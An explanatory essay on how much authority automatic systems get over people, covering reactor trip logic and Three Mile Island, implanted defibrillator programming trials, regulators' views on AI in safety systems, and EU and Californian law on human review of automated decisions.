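The protection system measures a few quantities, such as the reactor's power and the pressure, temperature and flow of its cooling water, and compares each with a fixed limit. If any crosses its limit, the system shuts the reactor down without asking the operators. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. The system cuts the current, and within a few seconds the rods fall in and stop the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. Engineers call this kind of shutdown a trip or a scram. A power cut also releases the rods and so shuts the reactor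 down.

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the products of the chain reaction are still decaying. The heat starts at about 6% of full power and is still over 1% an hour later, which is 30 megawatts or more in a large reactor. Without cooling, that is enough to melt the fuel. Automatic systems therefore also start emergency cooling when they detect that the reactor is losing water.

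A needless trip does much less harm than a missed one. Suppose a needless trip shuts down a 1,000-megawatt plant for a day and loses $1.2 million of electricity, while a missed trip leads to an accident costing $1 billion. The break-even probability of real danger is then about 0.12%, so the system should trip even when the danger is very probably not real.

This calculation assumes that shutting down is safe in itself, which was not true at Chernobyl in 1986. The control rods there had graphite sections at their lower ends. When the operators pressed the shutdown button, the graphite briefly raised the power in part of a reactor that was already unstable.

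### Voting among four channels

If a protection system relied on one sensor, as MCAS did on the Boeing 737 MAX, a single bad reading could set it off or keep it from acting. Reactors therefore have several channels, each with its own sensor and wiring, and shut down automatically only when enough of them detect a problem. A common design has four channels and requires two of them to detect the problem.

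Let *p* be the chance that a channel gives a false signal over some period, say 1%. If the channels fail independently, the chance that at least two of the four do so is

6*p*²(1 − *p*)² + 4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴ ≈ 0.0006, or 0.06%

Now let *p* be the chance that a channel fails to respond to a real danger, again 1%. The system misses the danger only if at least three channels fail, because any two working ones are enough for a trip. The chance of that is

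4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴ ≈ 0.000004, or 0.0004%

| Channels that must agree | Chance of a false shutdown | Chance of missing a danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 of 2 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.01% | 2% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.06% | 0.0004% |
| 3 of 4 | 0.0004% | 0.06% |

Requiring signals from two of four channels for a shutdown makes a missed danger about 150 times less likely than a false shutdown, which suits a plant where missing a danger does far more harm. Technicians can also take one channel out of service for testing and still have two-of-three protection.

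These figures are too optimistic because channels do not fail independently. The same technician may calibrate all four sensors wrongly, or all four may run the same faulty software. If one channel failure in 20 has a cause that disables all four channels at once, the chance of missing a danger rises to about 0.05%, more than 100 times the original figure. With the same share of common causes, the chance of a false shutdown rises only from 0.06% to 0.1%. A fifth channel of the same kind would hardly help. Designers do better by measuring different quantities with different equipment, so that a fault that hides a rise in temperature does not also hide a rise in pressure.

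An automatic shutdown can also fail because of equipment beyond the channels. In February 1983 the protection system at the Salem plant in New Jersey correctly sent a shutdown signal, but both circuit breakers failed to open and cut the current to the control rods. Opening either one would have been enough. Poor maintenance had made both liable to stick. An operator noticed and shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later.

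### What operators may start, block or stop

The Salem operator could step in because people can always start a shutdown by hand. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* calls for the manual route to depend on as little equipment as possible, and for a protective action started by hand to go to completion, as an automatic one does.

IEEE 603, a standard for reactor safety systems from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, still includes this principle. Once a protective action begins, the planned sequence must finish, and only a deliberate act by the operators may return the system to normal. The rods therefore cannot stop halfway down because a signal was brief or an operator changed their mind. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the 1991 edition compulsory for protection-system changes begun in 1998 or later (NRC, 1997).

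A trip is complete when the control rods are in, but completion is much harder to define for emergency cooling, which may have to run for days until somebody decides that the reactor needs less water. IEEE 603 does not forbid operators from intervening deliberately, so they may still reduce the flow once the pumps are running and the valves are open.

Operators can also block some trips in advance. A limit that makes sense at full power may prevent the reactor from starting up, so they switch that trip off for the start-up. The machine limits how long this deactivation lasts, because an interlock restores the trip as the power rises.

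Britain restricts operator intervention more tightly. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance for its inspectors, sets out the 30-minute rule. When a fault develops quickly, automatic systems should keep the plant safe for about 30 minutes without help from the operators. During that time the operators may start a safety system early, or step in if one doesn't work properly. They should not be able to turn off or weaken a system that is working correctly while the signal to start it is still present.

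ONR's reason for the thirty-minute rule is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress and face many alarms they do not yet understand. Slow reactions cannot be the reason, because thirty minutes is more than a thousand times as long as a driver needs to start braking. ONR did not derive the figure from a study of how long operators need. The rule also makes designers provide tanks and pumps large enough to work unaided.

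Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) counts the time before operators must act from when the control room learns that protection is needed, whereas the association of western European regulators counts it from the fault itself. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant. ONR accepts shorter times for simple jobs. For example, a crane driver who hears an alarm is already at the controls and only has to stop the crane.

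### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. With less heat leaving the reactor, the pressure of its cooling water rose. A relief valve opened, and about eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the protection system dropped the control rods into the core. The valve should have closed again a few seconds later, but it stuck open, and the reactor lost cooling water through it for more than two hours.

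After about two minutes, the pressure had dropped so far that emergency pumps started automatically, injecting about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) a minute. Within a few more minutes, the operators cut this to less than 100 gallons. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods that day, and inspections years later showed that about half of it had melted.

President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that if the operators had not cut the flow, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

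They cut it because they thought the reactor had too much water. They judged this from the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling pipes. The tank is partly full of steam, which cushions changes in pressure and keeps the hot water in the rest of the system from boiling. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) explains that operators learnt to watch this level closely, because a high level normally meant there was enough water. If the tank filled completely, the system would "go solid", meaning that it would have no steam to cushion it and a small change in temperature could cause a damaging surge in pressure.

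The rule of thumb failed because the leak was at the top of the pressurizer. Water flowed up into the tank on its way out, and steam forming in the rest of the system pushed more water after it. The level in the pressurizer rose while the reactor was running out of water. No instrument in the control room showed the level in the reactor itself.

| What the operators saw | What they concluded | What was happening |
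|---|---|---|
| The pressurizer was filling up | The reactor had too much water | Steam was pushing water out of the rest of the system |
| The relief valve's light showed that it had been told to close | The valve was closed | The valve was open |
| The pipe beyond the valve was hot | The valve had leaked slightly for weeks | Cooling water was pouring through it |

The operators did have evidence to the contrary, above all the falling pressure. But more than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, with no way to pick out the important ones, and some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that listed the alarms ran more than an hour behind. The written procedure for a relief valve stuck open included no warning that water would keep escaping until someone closed a second valve, the block valve. The operators closed it at 6:22 a.m.

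Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open on a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The pressurizer level rose, and the operators interfered with the emergency cooling. The event did little harm because the reactor was at only 9% power and they closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in a memo that the same event at full power could well damage the fuel. An NRC official and an engineer at another power company raised similar concerns, but nobody passed the warnings on to the plants.

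The President's Commission partly blamed the operators, but it also criticised their training, the procedures, the control room, the manufacturer and the NRC. Elish uses Three Mile Island as a main example of a moral crumple zone. It fits better than the Tempe crash, because these operators were paying attention and did what their training had taught them. The plant released only about 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine, while some 7.5 million stayed in the reactor's cooling system. The commission estimated that the accident would cost $1 billion to $1.86 billion if the owner could repair the reactor, but the reactor never ran again.

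### What changed in the control room

The NRC sent plants nine bulletins between April and July 1979, according to NRC's *Task II.K*. In one of the first, it told operators of Babcock & Wilcox reactors not to judge the amount of water by the pressurizer level alone. Once emergency injection had started, they had to keep it running for at least 20 minutes. After that, they could reduce it only if other pumps had taken over or the reactor's water was at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point at that pressure. The operators still made the decision, but they now had a test that would have given the right answer at Three Mile Island.

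Plants also had to install instruments that showed whether a relief valve was really open and how close the water was to boiling. Operators got new emergency procedures for responding to symptoms, such as water too close to boiling, so that they could keep the core cool before they knew what had broken. The NRC ran its own computer analyses to check the calculations behind these procedures, according to its *Task I.C Operating Procedures*. Training on simulators became much more thorough.

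### Authority for the machine and information for people

Three Mile Island is one of the strongest cases for machine authority. A simple rule, to add water when the pressure drops, did better than trained operators who had hours to think. A plant that followed the British guidance would have prevented them from cutting the flow in the first half-hour, because the pressure was still low enough to require cooling. That might have given them time to find the leak, as the crew at Davis-Besse did in 20 minutes. But the block valve at Three Mile Island wasn't closed for more than two hours, so the operators might still have cut the flow after 30 minutes.

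But the automatic systems could not have ended the accident by themselves. The relief valve was automatic too, and nothing in the plant detected that it had stuck open. Someone had to work that out and close the block valve. A light showing the relief valve's actual position would have made this much easier. Better information would also have removed the reason for cutting the flow of emergency cooling water.

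Plants also need well-informed people for accidents the designers did not plan for. At Fukushima in 2011, the automatic systems shut down all three running reactors when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out most of the plant's power, and workers had to improvise, at one point using car batteries to read instruments. ONR's 30-minute rule does not apply to accidents this severe, but its inspectors should still be very cautious about any claim that operators will act quickly during one.

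These two lessons conflict less than they seem to. The machine should have the final say over starting the cooling and keeping it running through the first confused minutes, because extra water seldom does serious harm. People should decide when to reduce the cooling, using a measurement that directly shows whether the core is safe.

### AI in protection systems

The protection systems described so far follow fixed rules that an operator can memorise. An AI system could instead learn to recognise dangerous patterns across thousands of measurements, perhaps before any single measurement reached its limit. Regulators have not explicitly banned this, but their requirements would be very hard to meet.

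*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024) sets out non-binding joint principles from the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators. The regulators contrast reactor protection, which acts when a measurement passes a defined limit, with AI that responds to situations nobody programmed it for. They prefer the simplest technology that will do the job. Where a failure could have very serious consequences, they think it would be "very challenging" to justify using AI at all.

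The regulators' most important objection is that no method exists to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail, and the voting calculation requires that figure. They also warn that AI systems used at several reactors could fail from a common cause. Four copies of one trained model would probably make the same error in an unfamiliar situation, so a vote among them would add little protection.

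The British regulator commissioned the safety consultancy Adelard to write a plan for assessing such systems. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) suggests that AI may not be feasible in some safety-critical uses, but it lists an AI trip function as a possible application if a conventional system or an operator backs it up. For a fault that develops quickly, relying on an operator would not satisfy the 30-minute rule, so the backup would have to be a conventional system.

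An AI that could trip the reactor but never block a trip would be easier to accept, since the ordinary channels would still work if it missed something. But if it had a 1% chance of a false signal and could trip the reactor on its own, it would raise the chance of a false shutdown from 0.06% to about 1.06%. Adelard notes that false alarms would cause outages, and the three regulators warn more generally against needlessly straining safety systems.

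ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (April 2026) reports few working uses of AI in nuclear plants, especially in support of safety. The regulator tried out two proposals for image-analysis AI and found no fundamental conflict with its rules. It wants to move gradually towards uses with more autonomy. It is also rewriting the principles behind the 30-minute rule, and the final version is due by the end of 2026. The consultation document, ONR (2026), updates the terms for software-based safety systems but announces no separate rule for AI.

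In the United States, the NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides in 2024 and found them generally sufficient for AI. Its website still gave this conclusion in November 2026. The finding is not an approval of AI for tripping reactors. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the NRC found its guides on safety-related software adequate but thought AI might need additional guidance. An NRC official quoted in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) said the rules were flexible enough but that explainability was more complicated.

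For now, the three regulators' principles leave more room for AI within limits that conventional equipment enforces. For example, an AI might adjust the reactor's power to save fuel, while an ordinary protection system would drop the rods if a measurement crossed its limit. The protection system would have final authority, even though the AI is more capable, because engineers can work out how often the simpler system will fail.

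## Implanted defibrillators

A reactor's protection system can act on weak evidence, because a needless shutdown does little harm compared with a missed accident. For years doctors used similar reasoning when they set implanted defibrillators to treat patients quickly, but a trial published in 2012 suggested that quick treatment was killing some patients.

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a small device under the skin of the upper chest, usually with one or more wires running into the heart. It treats two dangerous rhythms of the heart's lower chambers, the ventricles. In ventricular tachycardia they beat too fast, and in ventricular fibrillation they quiver and pump almost no blood. A person in ventricular fibrillation loses consciousness within seconds and usually dies without a shock. An unconscious patient can't give permission, and their doctor may be miles away.

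### From heartbeat to shock

An implanted defibrillator (ICD) times the gap between heartbeats and sorts fast rhythms into zones. *A Cumulative Electrical Risk Score Is Associated with Appropriate ICD Therapy* describes the settings at one hospital. Between 170 and 200 beats a minute, the ICD only records the rhythm. Above 200, it starts treatment once 30 of the last 40 beats have been that fast, which takes about 9 seconds. Above 250, it needs only eight beats, or about 2 seconds.

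Heart rate alone can mislead an ICD, because exercise can push a healthy heart above 170 beats per minute, and so can atrial fibrillation, a disordered rhythm of the upper chambers. ICDs therefore run further checks, described in guidance from four heart-rhythm societies, the *2015 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/SOLAECE expert consensus statement* (Wilkoff, Fauchier and colleagues, 2015). One check compares the electrical shape of each beat with a stored example of the patient's normal beat. If the shapes match, the signal probably came from the upper chambers by the usual route. Devices with a wire in an upper chamber can also compare the rates of the upper and lower chambers. The lower chambers beat faster in more than 80% of ventricular tachycardias.

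If the rhythm still looks dangerous, the ICD usually starts with pacing, a burst of eight or more small pulses slightly faster than the tachycardia. Many tachycardias are a wave of electrical activity circling a scar, and a well-timed pulse can block the wave's path. Patients seldom find pacing painful. For rhythms between 188 and 250 beats a minute, a second burst raised the success rate from 64% to 83%. If pacing fails, the device charges and delivers a shock, which usually hurts if the patient is awake.

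Doctors call a false activation "inappropriate therapy", a term that covers needless pacing as well as needless shocks. *A Case of VF Misclassification Corrected by VF Therapy Assurance* describes a 58-year-old woman whose implanted defibrillator misclassified atrial fibrillation as ventricular fibrillation. Her doctors had set it cautiously, to treat only rates of at least 222 beats per minute, and only after 30 beats. The device paced her heart while it charged for a shock, and by luck the pacing ended the episode.

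### Why doctors first favoured speed

The first ICD patients had all survived a cardiac arrest, so doctors had reason to expect another. They also knew that fibrillation becomes harder to stop the longer it lasts. Early devices did not store recordings of the heart's signals, so doctors had little idea how many shocks were needless. Until the 2010s, devices on manufacturers' standard settings typically started pacing or charging within 3 to 5 seconds.

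Doctors later began implanting ICDs in people who were at risk but had never had a dangerous rhythm, a use called primary prevention. These patients needed treatment less often, so a larger share of the treatment they received was needless. In early studies, the annual rate of needless shocks was 37 to 50% for fast rhythms from the upper chambers alone. In modern trials, it is 1 to 5% for all causes combined.

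### The MADIT-RIT trial

MADIT-RIT tested whether doctors could reduce needless treatment by changing the settings. The investigators randomly assigned 1,500 primary prevention patients to one of three programmes. They excluded people with permanent atrial fibrillation, an earlier implant or a heart attack in the previous three months. An independent panel judged whether each treatment was appropriate.

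The table draws on the American College of Cardiology's *Review of Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality with ICD Programming (MADIT-RIT)* (2014). The last three rows give hazard ratios, which compare the rate of an event with its rate under conventional settings, so a ratio of 0.5 means half the rate. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
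| Wait at 170–199 beats a minute | 2.5 s | No treatment | 60 s |
| Wait at 200–249 | 1 s | 2.5 s | 12 s |
| Wait at 250 or more | 1 s | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Patients with needless pacing | 104 | 20 | 25 |
| Patients with needless shocks | 31 | 14 | 15 |
| First needless treatment | 1 | 0.21 (0.13–0.34) | 0.24 (0.15–0.40) |
| Death from any cause | 1 | 0.45 (0.24–0.85) | 0.56 (0.30–1.02) |
| First fainting episode | 1 | 1.32 (0.71–2.47) | 1.09 (0.58–2.05) |

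Over an average of 1.4 years, 6.6% of the conventional group died, compared with 3.2% of the high-rate group. The delayed group also had fewer deaths than the conventional group, but that difference fell just short of being statistically significant.

The more cautious devices also gave fewer patients treatment that the panel considered appropriate, 9% in the high-rate group compared with 22% in the conventional group. If all of that treatment had been saving lives, the high-rate group should have had more deaths. Many of the treated tachycardias must have been about to stop by themselves. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* makes the general point that stopping a fast rhythm does not prove the patient would otherwise have died.

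It is less clear why deaths fell. The investigators suggested that fewer needless shocks meant less damage to the heart muscle, but they cautioned that few patients had died, according to Cardiovascular Business' *AHA*. Shocks alone can hardly explain the difference, because the high-rate group had 17 fewer patients with needless shocks than the conventional group and about 18 fewer deaths. Nearly every needless shock would have had to be fatal. The difference in needless pacing was much larger, at 84 patients, so the American College of Cardiology suspects that pacing does more harm than doctors had thought. Chance may also have exaggerated the benefit.

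Observational studies cannot settle this, because patients with sicker hearts receive more shocks. In an earlier trial, patients who received needless shocks were about twice as likely to die. But *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* cites a comparison by Kleemann and colleagues, in which shocks caused by a broken wire were not linked to a worse outlook, while repeated shocks set off by atrial fibrillation were. A wire can break without the patient's heart getting worse, so the comparison suggests that part of the danger comes from the underlying disease. MADIT-RIT avoids this problem by assigning the settings at random. It provides good evidence that cautious settings are safer for patients like those in the trial, even though nobody knows exactly how the harm arises.

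### What a few seconds of waiting gains

If a needless treatment is a hundredth as bad as a death, the break-even probability is about 1%, so an ICD that had to decide at once should treat almost any suspicious rhythm. But like ACAS X, an ICD can wait and check again.

In an invented example, 100 fast episodes have each lasted 2.5 seconds. Twenty are dangerous and will continue. The other 80 are harmless, and 60 of them will end within the next 6 seconds. If the device waits those 6 seconds, 40 episodes remain, 20 of them dangerous. The probability that an episode is dangerous has risen from 20% to 50%, and 60 patients have avoided a needless treatment.

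The wait does some harm in the 20 dangerous cases. In a cardiac arrest without resuscitation, each minute before the shock lowers the chance of survival by very roughly 10 percentage points. A six-second wait would then lower it by one point, which amounts to 0.2 deaths across the 20 episodes. The 60 needless treatments that waiting avoids would have done as much harm as 0.6 deaths, if each is a hundredth as bad as a death. Waiting is therefore better, although 20% was already far above the break-even probability. It would still be better as long as a needless treatment was more than 1/300 as bad as a death.

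Waiting helps only while harmless episodes are still ending. If none of the remaining 20 harmless episodes were going to end in the next 6 seconds, waiting that long would cause a further 0.2 deaths with no benefit. The right wait also depends on the heart rate. At 180 beats a minute, the heart usually still pumps enough blood to keep the patient conscious, so the delayed programme in MADIT-RIT could allow a minute. At 250 beats a minute, it allowed 2.5 seconds.

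A patient who faints during the wait may fall or crash a car. MADIT-RIT found no clear increase in fainting, but its figures for the high-rate group do not rule out more than twice as much fainting.

Raising the heart-rate threshold also carries a risk. Ringquist, Bianco and Tung (2026), in *Heart Rate Threshold Settings for Ventricular Tachycardia in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-defibrillators*, studied the LifeVest, a defibrillator worn outside the body. They found that 15% of appropriate shocks were for tachycardias of 150 to 170 beats a minute, and that 30% of the patients who received these shocks lost consciousness. The three, two of whom work for the manufacturer, recommend considering a threshold of 150, the device's default. The finding is still a useful warning that some people can collapse at a heart rate most ICDs would now leave untreated.

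### Later trials and current settings

Two other large randomised trials tested longer waits. In PROVIDE, with 1,670 patients, the longer wait cut shocks of all kinds by 36% over two years and deaths by about 30%. In ADVANCE III, with 1,902 patients, it reduced treatments, needless shocks and hospital admissions but did not clearly reduce deaths, possibly because devices in its comparison group already waited about 5.4 seconds at 200 beats a minute, compared with about 3.4 in the other two trials. Wilkoff and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of six studies in which device settings designed to reduce treatment lowered the risk of death by 30% and halved needless shocks, without increasing fainting.

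Their guidance is to make the ICD wait 6 to 12 seconds, or 30 beats. Counting beats shortens the wait for faster rhythms, from 9 seconds at 200 beats a minute to 6 seconds at 300. For primary prevention, the slowest rate the device treats should be between 185 and 200 beats a minute. There is less evidence for people who have already had a dangerous rhythm. Only 477 of them took part in ADVANCE III, and the other main studies included none.

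Doctors have since reported cases in which ICDs with the recommended settings failed to treat patients. Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2020), in *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*, revised the settings for each manufacturer's devices to make this less likely, but kept the general approach. They point out that a patient who avoids a needless shock never knows it, whereas doctors record a failure to treat in detail. Case reports will therefore always make cautious settings look worse than they are, though the reports are still valuable for finding a fault in a particular device.

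*Impact of Statement-Concordant Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Programming on Therapy Reduction* (Koya, Temma and colleagues, 2025) describes one such failure at a Japanese hospital. A patient began taking a drug to control the heart's rhythm, and a later tachycardia was too slow for the ICD to treat. Such drugs can slow a tachycardia without preventing it, so a threshold that was right at the time of the operation may later be too high. Among 126 matched patients, 11% of those with the recommended settings received any treatment, compared with 33% of the others. Needless shocks were no less common with the recommended settings, but only five patients had any.

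Children need higher thresholds because their hearts normally beat faster. *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children* reports that, over 14 years, 22% of patients received needless shocks. These shocks dropped quickly after doctors raised the threshold for fibrillation to at least 220 beats per minute and lengthened the wait before a shock, and the devices still detected life-threatening rhythms as well as before.

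### Authority in advance

During an episode, the ICD has the final say over whether to shock the patient. The LifeVest, a wearable defibrillator, sounds an alarm before a shock, and a conscious wearer can prevent the shock by holding down two buttons. If the wearer faints and lets go, the device delivers it. This is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the human has a limited time to veto the machine's action. A patient who is able to use the veto probably does not need a shock yet, since being able to use it is evidence of that. However, the alarm and the pause delay treatment.

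With an ICD, people make their decisions before the emergency or after it. The patient agrees to the implant, and a doctor sets the heart rates that trigger treatment, how long the device waits, and which treatments it gives. Stiles and colleagues want the two to decide together, according to the patient's condition and wishes. The patient's consent is stronger than a driver's consent to automatic braking, because the patient bears most of the harm whether the device shocks needlessly or fails to treat a dangerous rhythm. But it means little if nobody has told the patient that needless shocks happen, or that a longer wait makes them rarer.

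The manufacturer may have more influence over the settings than either of them. Perrotta, Calò and colleagues, in *Adherence to consensus-based implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming and impact on therapy delivery* (2026), examined 4,021 Italian patients with Boston Scientific devices. Before 2020, only 0.3% of devices met all the criteria for high-rate programming, although MADIT-RIT had appeared years earlier. Boston Scientific changed its default settings in June 2020, and by 2023 the figure was 15%. Doctors rarely changed the settings later. Some of the patients may have needed lower thresholds, but such a low figure suggests that many doctors accepted the default.

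After an episode, doctors can review the recordings, often remotely, and adjust the device. In one randomised study that Wilkoff and colleagues cite, patients with home monitoring had 52% fewer needless shocks. Some ICDs also vibrate or sound a tone when a wire may be failing, which gives the clinic a chance to act before the fault causes a shock.

During a run of needless shocks, staff can hold a strong magnet over the ICD, which on most models suspends shocks until they remove the magnet. This overrides the device, but only if someone with a magnet is there. For a lasting change, a clinician can turn off the shocks in a few minutes without surgery and leave on any pacing for a slow heartbeat.

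Deactivation matters most near the end of life. When someone is dying of cancer or heart failure, the heart's rhythm often becomes unstable, and an ICD may deliver painful shocks in the last hours without adding any time the person would want. Patients can ask for the shocks to be turned off, and doctors generally treat this as refusing a treatment, like declining a ventilator. Because the device cannot detect that a patient no longer wants to be saved, someone has to ask about deactivation early, while the patient can still answer and a clinician with the right equipment can still reach them.

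### Machine learning and the decision to shock

The checks in current ICDs are mostly simple rules, with hundreds of settings that doctors can adjust. *TinyML Design Contest for Life-Threatening Ventricular Arrhythmia Detection* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition to replace them with machine learning. More than 150 teams entered. Their programs had to run on an $11 circuit board with 64 kilobytes of working memory and classify 5-second recordings as dangerous or not. The organisers concluded that the winning designs could match or beat the industry's current methods.

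The evidence for that conclusion is narrower than the 38,000 recordings suggest, because they came from 90 people, only 14 of whom were in the test set. Each recording also began 0.6 seconds after the one before, so neighbouring recordings shared 88% of their signal. A year contains about 6.3 million separate 5-second periods, so a program that gave a false alarm in one of every 10,000 would do so about 630 times a year, unless the ICD ran it only after the heart rate crossed a threshold.

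Machine learning is further along in sorting recordings for doctors. *A Large, Real‐World Cohort Analysis of Arrhythmia Detection and Therapeutic Interventions* used algorithms for implanted monitors, which record the heart's activity but cannot shock it. In validation tests, the algorithms removed 88.2% or 97.4% of false detections, depending on the type of rhythm, and kept more than 99% of true ones. *A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification* (van Krimpen, John and colleagues, 2026) applies a neural network to fast upper-chamber rhythms recorded by pacemakers and defibrillators.

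Losing up to 1% of true detections is acceptable when the result is a report that a doctor reads later. If the same algorithm could block shocks, it might leave as many as 100 of every 10,000 real emergencies untreated. The 2015 guidance already limits this kind of risk for the simpler checks by letting them withhold treatment only at heart rates up to about 230 beats a minute. Above that, the device relies on heart rate alone. A learned classifier could work within the same limit.

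Researchers are also exploring systems that would continuously adjust an ICD's settings using the patient's data, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*. Such a system might have lowered the Japanese patient's threshold when the new drug slowed the tachycardia. It would also take over the choice of settings, the main decision doctors now make for the device, so doctors would need to set the range of settings it could use.

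## Decisions about people: the law on human review and how well review works

An implanted defibrillator may have only seconds to act, but an insurer reviewing a request to pay for one has days, long enough for a doctor to read the patient's records. California gives health insurers up to five working days for most such requests and 72 hours for urgent ones. A bank considering a loan or an employer sorting job applications can usually take at least as long.

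People can make these decisions quickly enough, so speed doesn't justify giving a machine the final say. A mistake can also damage someone's health or reputation, or deprive them of liberty or income, and that person will want somebody to appeal to. Lawmakers in California and the European Union therefore require human involvement, but their laws give the human quite different duties. Experiments also give reason to doubt that reviewers catch many of the machine's mistakes.

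### A clinician for every denial

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers' decisions about whether a treatment is medically necessary. Software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision, and they must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers may still use software to sort requests or recommend an answer, provided the software does not rely solely on data about groups of patients.

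The ban mentions denials, delays and changes but not approvals. Another sentence reserves every determination of medical necessity to clinicians, so it is not entirely clear whether software may approve a request by itself. Treating approvals and denials differently would make sense, because a wrongful denial can harm a patient, while a wrongful approval wastes money. If a wrongful denial is 20 times as bad as a wrongful approval, an insurer should refuse care only when it is more than about 95% sure that the patient does not need it.

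A clinician's signature does not by itself guarantee a careful review. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) reported that the insurer's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims picked out by software over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system dealt with routine, low-cost procedures that patients had already received. Under SB 1120, 1.2 seconds would hardly count as considering a patient's circumstances, but a regulator would need the insurer's records to find out how long its doctors spent.

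### The right to avoid a purely automated decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of an online loan application. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, a machine may decide first, but the person can then ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

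The EU's Court of Justice has made it harder for a company to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions simply by having an employee confirm whatever the machine recommends. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

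The court disagreed, relying on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Without this rule, the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would have no duty to give one and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

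Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that the ruling can apply even when bank staff take part in the decision, if they follow the score nearly every time. The court's test shares a weakness with Douer and Meyer's measure of responsibility, because it treats a careful employee who nearly always agrees with the score the same as one who never checks it.

The test is also awkward for the agency because, as Verfassungsblog points out, the same score could count as a decision at one bank and only as information at another, and the agency has to inform people before it knows how each bank will use it. One remedy would be to treat every credit score as a decision. US law already requires credit agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, whatever the lender does with the score.

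In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The change would have let companies use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed an early compromise draft from the member states that dropped the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks could begin only once the European Parliament had agreed its own position. Article 22 applies as it stands until the member states and Parliament reach a deal.

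### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems for uses it classes as high-risk, including hiring, education, credit, public benefits and law enforcement. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

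Organisations that use such a system also have duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and they must inform people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

Article 14 of the AI Act does not require a person to approve each decision. An employer could let software reject job applicants by itself if a competent employee could monitor and stop it, although Article 22 of the GDPR might still forbid this. The AI Act also does not set a minimum time for reviewing each case or a share of errors that overseers must catch. *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues, 2023) cites criticism that the draft law did not specify how oversight should work or how to measure its results. That criticism still applies to the final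 text of Article 14.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second check helps less if both people tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each checker misses 30% of false matches. If their misses are independent, 9% of false matches get past both. But if half the false matches are convincing lookalikes that each checker misses 50% of the time, and the other half are easy ones that each misses 10% of the time, 13% get past both.

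Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the law a week before the deadline. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in products such as medical devices. The firm notes that many of the technical standards companies need are still unfinished.

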